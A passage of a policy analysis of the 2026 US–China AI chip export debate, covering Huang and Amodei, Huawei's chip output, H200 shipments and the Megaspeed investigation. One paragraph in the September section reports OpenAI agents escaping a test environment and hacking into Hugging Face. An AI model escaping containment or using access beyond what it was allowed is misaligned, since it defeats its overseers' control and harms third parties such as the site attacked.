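Electricity is a smaller obstacle, as Huang said. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 48 gigawatts, less than an eighth of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

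But it would also take about 39 million Ascend chips of the average 2026 type, and Huawei is making 1.5 million. China can power far more chips than it can produce. Epoch AI notes that even the Horinger site has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

Using more chips also costs more. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT, assuming a 950DT costs $20,000. At the price reported in September, the B300 would offer more than six times as much.

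### Has anyone trained a model on Chinese chips?

"There's never been a Chinese AI model trained on Chinese chips," Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said on the podcast *Plain English* in November 2026, as quoted in The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026). He added that China's frontier models, which he placed eight to ten months behind America's, had all used chips that were smuggled, rented remotely or bought with Trump's permission.

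Buchanan's first sentence is almost certainly wrong. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, two of them trained on Chinese chips. Huawei has also described training its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend processors.

The biggest counterexample is Meituan's LongCat-2.0. In June 2026 the company said it had trained and run the model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* explains that this included pre-training, the most demanding stage, in which a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of text. Few Chinese developers have pre-trained models on domestic chips, though many run finished models on them.

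Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the published description of the model, mentions only "AI ASIC superpods" and does not name the chips' maker. Cunningham noted Meituan's statement that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950, and suggests Huawei's older 910B or a similar Chinese chip with 64 GB.

The amount of work is plausible too. A common rule estimates training FLOPs as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model.) LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion of them but uses only about 48 billion for each token, and it learned from 35 trillion tokens:

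6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOPs

Cunningham calculates that 50,000 chips of the 910B class could do this in about 33 days. Meituan says the run finished without reverting to an earlier version of the model. It hasn't said how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips, so outsiders can't check how much work the weaker hardware required. But the run counts against the strongest form of ChinaTalk's argument, since a large cluster of weak chips evidently can train a large model.

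Buchanan's claim about frontier models is better supported. In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, slightly above GPT-5.5 (58.6) but well below Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2). According to Cunningham, it performed on par with smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in independent tests. Cunningham also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

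Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for most of a year, could support a programme on the scale of Kimi K3. The final run would take about 49 days on 50,000 of them, compared with about five days on the same number of GB300s. So export controls may not stop a Chinese lab from building such a model, but they slow each attempt and leave less time for others.

### How much each chip sold adds to China's total

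An Nvidia sale raises China's total computing power by the amount sold, minus any resulting drop in what Chinese factories produce and sell. Huang assumed the factories would otherwise have supplied the same amount, in which case the sale adds nothing. If the factories sell everything they make with or without the sale, it adds its full amount.

Suppose Nvidia sells one million H200s to China in a year, each counted as one H100-equivalent. That sales figure and the reductions below are illustrative, but Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents.

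| Illustrative response | Huawei output lost | Net gain for China | Gain per H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei still sells everything | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| A fifth of the imported computing power replaces Huawei's | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0.80 |
| Each H200 replaces one average Ascend | 590,000 | 410,000 | 0.41 |
| Huawei sells nothing at all | 880,000 | 120,000 | 0.12 |

Even the last case leaves China with more computing power, because Huawei can't lose more sales than it has. A smaller number of H200s could in theory replace an equal amount of Chinese computing power, and counting Cambricon and the smaller makers could make the lost output larger. But if Nvidia withheld a large number of chips in 2026, Huawei could not fully replace them, as Huang suggests it would, because it doesn't have the memory to make that many more chips.

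The evidence for 2026 fits the first two rows best. Liang's (2026) *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* reported that the 910C was sold out in August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. The price rises in September also support those rows. A company that sells out while raising its prices would probably respond to an Nvidia sale by charging less rather than making fewer chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

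A limit on the quality of each chip would only partly address this, because during a shortage even a chip no better than Huawei's adds to China's total computing power. ChinaTalk describes one such limit in the SCALE Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. The bill would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chips that China can make at scale.

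Over several years Huang's argument is stronger. Selling to Nvidia's customers would give Huawei money to expand and experience in fixing its software. Suppose, again for illustration, that Nvidia sells a million H200s a year for three years and Huawei loses no output during that period. China gains three million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario has Huawei producing 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If competition from Nvidia reduced that by a fifth, China would lose about three million, which would cancel out the gain by the end of 2030. Until then China would have more computing power than it would without Nvidia's sales, including in the years that Patel considered critical.

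Nobody knows whether Nvidia's return would reduce Huawei's later output by a fifth, much less, or more. A lack of money does not seem to be holding back Chinese memory production. Shares in CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company, according to Cunningham. The Chinese government can also protect Huawei by requiring buyers to use domestic chips. The more it does so, the less American sales slow Huawei, and the more each imported chip adds to China's total computing power.

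### How strong is the hold of CUDA?

Huang's case for selling also depends on CUDA keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform. Moving a model off CUDA is hard. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

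Better software can also make the same chips run models much faster. In one test on an Nvidia GB300 system, each chip produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. This supports Huang's point that a model may run much better on the chips its developers tuned it for.

Still, a leading lab can do most of its work without CUDA. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Switching takes effort, as Huang said, but Anthropic switched when it had enough reason to, and Chinese labs have an even stronger reason because they cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

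DeepSeek has partly moved to Huawei's chips. Nine days after Huang warned on the podcast about DeepSeek and Huawei, the company released a preview of its V4 model, optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's chips for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

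Cunningham judges that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training. That does not show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them. The company seems to have adopted Ascend chips mainly for running models, where they are more competitive.

Some evidence supports Huang's claim that restrictions help Huawei build an ecosystem. Chinese labs short of chips have to learn to program Ascend well, and Huawei can use what they learn to improve CANN. The 950 also supports CUDA's style of programming, which makes it easier to move existing CUDA programs to it. But Epoch AI says CANN remains years behind and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

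Huang was right that Chinese open models have spread widely. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many companies' models, sends about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models, by Cunningham's count. Meituan said a preview of LongCat-2.0 had become one of the three most-used models there, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others.

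It is much less clear that these models will lead users abroad to buy Chinese chips. Developers who use a model through OpenRouter do not choose the hardware. LongCat-2.0 is the Chinese model that best fits Huang's fears, but those who download it can run it on GPUs such as Nvidia's, and Meituan provides instructions for doing so as well as for using NPUs, the type of chip that Huawei makes.

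## May to December 2026: the dispute after the podcast and the Megaspeed investigation

Amodei and Huang kept their positions on chip sales after the podcast. Neither man used the North Korea comparison again in public remarks reported from July to October. They argued instead about Chinese open models and how worried people should be about AI. Decisions in Beijing and an investigation into one of Nvidia's customers affected Nvidia's business in China more than anything either man said.

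### July: Amodei asks for chip controls, not a ban on open models

In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which approached the best American models at a fraction of their cost, and soon let anyone download it. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of distillation. In response, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other firms signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes it as Huang's letter. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitors in closed models, signed after first abstaining. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business.

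Amodei replied in a blog post on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought a ban on Chinese models would do little for security because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." Instead he wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

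This was the policy he had argued for in January, without the comparison to nuclear weapons. It also follows from the fact that nobody can recall a published model, so a government that wants to limit what Chinese labs release has to act earlier, by restricting chips or copying. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition, so his opposition to one is some evidence against the charge that he picks policies to protect his company. The evidence is weak because chip controls hold back the same competitors at an earlier stage.

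Kimi K3 is harder for Amodei to explain, because Moonshot built it while the chip controls were in force. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of "illicitly" extracting capabilities from its models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). If this extraction, known as distillation, accounts for much of K3's quality, the controls left open a major way to catch up, and if it doesn't, Moonshot came close to the frontier with limited hardware. Either way, chips look like less of a bottleneck than Amodei claimed in January, although he could answer that Moonshot would have done even better with more of them.

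### September: Huang on AI risk

Huang set out his views on AI risk on *The Ezra Klein Show*, in an episode published on 23 September. Much of the conversation was about a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the website for sharing open models. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang attributed the incident to two engineering failures: the testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had told the software which ways of reaching its goal were off limits. If labs could not contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down".

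Huang called the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction irresponsible and unscientific. He again cited the failed forecast about radiologists that he had used against Patel. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity at about the same time.

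Huang did support independent safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying its products and 20% into designing them, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expected the labs to reverse that balance, and thought the compute they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. Nvidia would presumably sell much of that compute and so benefit from this safety work, but that is no reason to reject it.

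In April Huang had offered Patel little besides dialogue as a protection against dangerous AI. By September he was saying that a company should not release AI it can't control, and should close if it can't contain its tests. American courts and regulators could enforce that rule on an American lab but not on a Chinese one. Patel had asked about Chinese labs, and the rule makes his question more pressing. If Huang thinks an uncontrolled lab in California should close, he needs a reason to supply chips to one that no American authority could close. He might reply that Beijing has its own reasons to keep its labs under control, but he does not make that argument in Dina's account.

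Six days later, on 29 September, President Trump hosted Huang, Amodei and other technology executives for lunch at the White House, and they agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Just afterwards, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) attributes this account to unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The account concerns warnings about AI in general and does not mention chips or China.

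Stan also writes that Amodei and Huang had moved far apart on regulation. Amodei, like OpenAI's Sam Altman, wanted heavier regulation and slower development, while Huang wanted no new AI laws. A slowdown makes Amodei's position on chips more important to him, because he has argued that democracies can safely slow down only if they have a lead. Huang was also promoting "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, so his objection in April to frightening people with talk of nuclear bombs did not extend to all dramatic language.

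### Beijing keeps most of the H200s out

By May, US officials had approved the sale of 272,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to Chinese customers under the January rule, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). Some of the buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies that it says assist China's armed forces. Being listed does not make a company a military user under the rule, but the listings support Chhabra's doubt that officials can separate civilian from military customers in China.

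Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in mid-July that Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries were still negligible. China's government was the main obstacle. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that it was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", but it remained focused on self-sufficiency.

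In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Huang had told Patel in April that China had fully powered data centres standing empty, but most of the H200s could not be sent there.

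AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Washington had approved ten buyers, and several had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. If all ten had done so, the total would be 100,000 chips at about $24,000 apiece, so the real number was probably in the tens of thousands. Even 100,000 would be only about 4% of the AI computing power that ChinaTalk estimated China already had.

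Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, about a ninth of what Huawei was charging for a 950DT card, so Nvidia can't have recorded most of them as sales in that quarter. The reported number of chips is also more than twice what US officials had approved by May. If it is right, the stored chips would have added more than a fifth to China's computing power.

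On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said "national security dynamics" were changing Nvidia's market, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle.

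In 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep the H200 out of China. This weakens Huang's argument, because American chips can keep Chinese developers on American technology only if the Chinese government lets the chips in. It also supports Amodei's claim that the United States can't get China "addicted". But if Amodei is right that chips decide who leads in AI and that these are the decisive years, China's leaders made a strange choice when they left so many chips in a warehouse. They may not expect powerful AI soon, or they may have judged that protecting Huawei was worth the delay.

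### The Megaspeed investigation

US agencies were also investigating whether Nvidia chips had reached China without a licence. Their main suspect was Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company spun off from a Chinese gaming business. According to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026), it was long one of Nvidia's bigger customers. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. That is twice what Nvidia earned from all its licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. Nobody has publicly established how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, went to China.

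Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws. On 12 November it added that it had cooperated with US authorities and hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. A reliable inventory could dispel much of the suspicion by showing that the chips are still in Megaspeed's data centres and have not gone to China, but it would not show who has been using them over the internet.

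The Commerce and Justice Departments described their Megaspeed inquiry in a joint statement on 16 November, summarised in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Commerce began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. American agents also inspected Megaspeed that month, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

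Nvidia's spokesperson had mocked Anthropic's "tall tales" about smuggling only weeks before Nvidia stopped these sales. Nvidia may not yet have known of the government's suspicions, but by June it was worried enough about one large customer to give up that customer's business.

Singapore had started its own inquiry in February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that the police did not investigate Megaspeed's former chief executive for espionage. In February 2026 they concluded that there was insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over the declarations. They did warn her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November that their investigation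 of Megaspeed and six other people would continue, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports.

The ministry's statement also shows why American export controls are hard to enforce abroad. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so its police can act only when someone breaks Singapore's own laws. They learned of the US government's interest in Megaspeed only when American agents arrived for a voluntary inspection in June 2025. To trace the servers, they wanted information about Supermicro, an American supplier. The ministry says that Supermicro's cooperation was limited, and that repeated requests to US authorities for help since July 2025 have produced little.

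On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Officials usually refuse licences for sales to listed firms. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were involved in diversion, or would be, but it did not find them guilty of it.

By then, 17 months had passed since Nvidia's own halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

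The listing's wording disappointed some of its supporters. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that it lacked a footnote that often extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. The footnote could matter a great deal because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected his reading. A Commerce official said existing rules already give the United States authority over all advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

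### Huang leaves and returns

Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to extramarital affairs, one of them with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. Nvidia made Kress interim chief executive. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the company's chair soon said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back. On 22 November, Trump publicly called for his return. The next day, the board unanimously reinstated him as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia said that senior US officials had given the board confidence that his return posed no national security risk.

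*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but he wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance. Independent directors are still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. The board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer. One governance expert told CBS News that the directors had shown a "lack of courage" (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026).

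### How the affair bears on the argument about chips

The Megaspeed case is most useful as evidence about enforcement. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $10 billion. Megaspeed's reported purchases fall between those figures, and Commerce did notice something suspicious in 2024. According to the joint statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration have also charged 17 people in six investigations of alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. This fits Amodei's view that trade on this scale attracts attention. But he was counting on well-enforced controls, and two years passed between the start of the inquiry and the Entity List decision.

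If the allegations are true, they also suggest that Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia's chips enough to take legal risks for them. As further evidence of this demand, Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that, according to public records, Chinese universities on a US blacklist obtained Nvidia chips. Such demand fits Huang's statement that Nvidia's chips are better than Chinese ones, but it is harder to reconcile with his statement that China already has all the compute it needs.

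Until the directors and the Justice Department finish their investigations, Nvidia's assurances about where its chips end up deserve less weight than before, because outsiders have to rely partly on what the company knows and chooses to report. Huang's claims about how many chips Huawei can make and whether developers depend on CUDA are less affected, because people can check them without trusting him and his private life has no bearing on either question.

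The historian Anne Applebaum sees the government's credibility as the bigger problem. In *What Happens to the Microchips Sold to China?* (2026), she calls the scandal a story about conflicts of interest. She argues that Nvidia's growth has supported the American economy under Trump and depended partly on his administration easing export controls. Her argument is a reason to distrust the process that approved the H200 sales, though the sales could still have been a good idea.

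None of this settles whether AI chips are comparable to nuclear weapons. People smuggle many harmless goods because they are scarce and valuable. To support Amodei's comparison, investigators would have to show what somebody did with diverted chips, but the American and Singaporean statements are about who bought the hardware and where it went. US officials would hardly have delayed blacklisting a suspected supplier of warheads for fear of upsetting the customer's government, so the delay in listing Megaspeed suggests that they do not think of chips as Amodei does. They could, however, be underestimating the danger.

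Commentators on both sides used the affair to support their views. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026), Bonnie Jenkins, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, placed chip controls in the same tradition as controls on weapons of mass destruction. This ties chips to nuclear weapons more loosely than Amodei's comparison did, since the tradition also covers ordinary military equipment. On the other side, Wilkins complained in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (2026) that lawmakers invoke "national security" without explaining the danger, and suspected that they mainly want to protect American economic power. The complaint is fair to many of the speeches that followed the scandal, but less so to Amodei and Patel, who had named specific dangers such as automated hacking.

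### The rules and the bills at the start of December

The US tightened its policy after the scandal, but mostly for data centres outside China. In mid-November the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips in other countries. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which suggests that Commerce had not wanted it.

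| | Under the January 2026 rule | At the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 for customers in China | Case-by-case licences, with a volume cap and screening | Same rule, but Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping |
| Blackwell and Vera Rubin for China | Withheld | Withheld |
| Chinese companies' own data centres abroad | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Not covered | Case-by-case licences for advanced American AI chips |
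| Remote users of an H200 in China | Exporter must list those from certain countries; buyer must keep out unauthorised ones | Same |

The new rule deals with remote access indirectly. Officials can refuse chips to an operator that seems likely to rent them to Chinese companies, but the requirement, as the department described it, applies to exporting chips, not to renting time on chips already in place. A year earlier, Chhabra had asked the Senate to close off the rental of compute in third countries, which the rule partly does.

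Congress may go further through the annual defence bill. By 24 November, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were on course to become part of it, with support from both parties and from AI developers including OpenAI. The Chip Security Act is Senator Cotton's tracking measure, which Warren had said in February she would join, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill by mid-October. None of the three chip measures had become law by the start of December.

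The scandal made their passage more likely. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing Republican support for tighter controls. Huang agreed to testify in private before the House, and Lutnick before the Senate. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China can use. However, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Huang's return has not eased the pressure on Nvidia, according to The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026).

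Together, the three measures resemble what Amodei asked for in July, with controls on both chips and the machines that make them. They would still fall short of his embargo. As first written, the AI Overwatch Act bans only Blackwell chips, and only for two years, so the administration could keep licensing the H200 and Beijing could keep deciding how many to let in.
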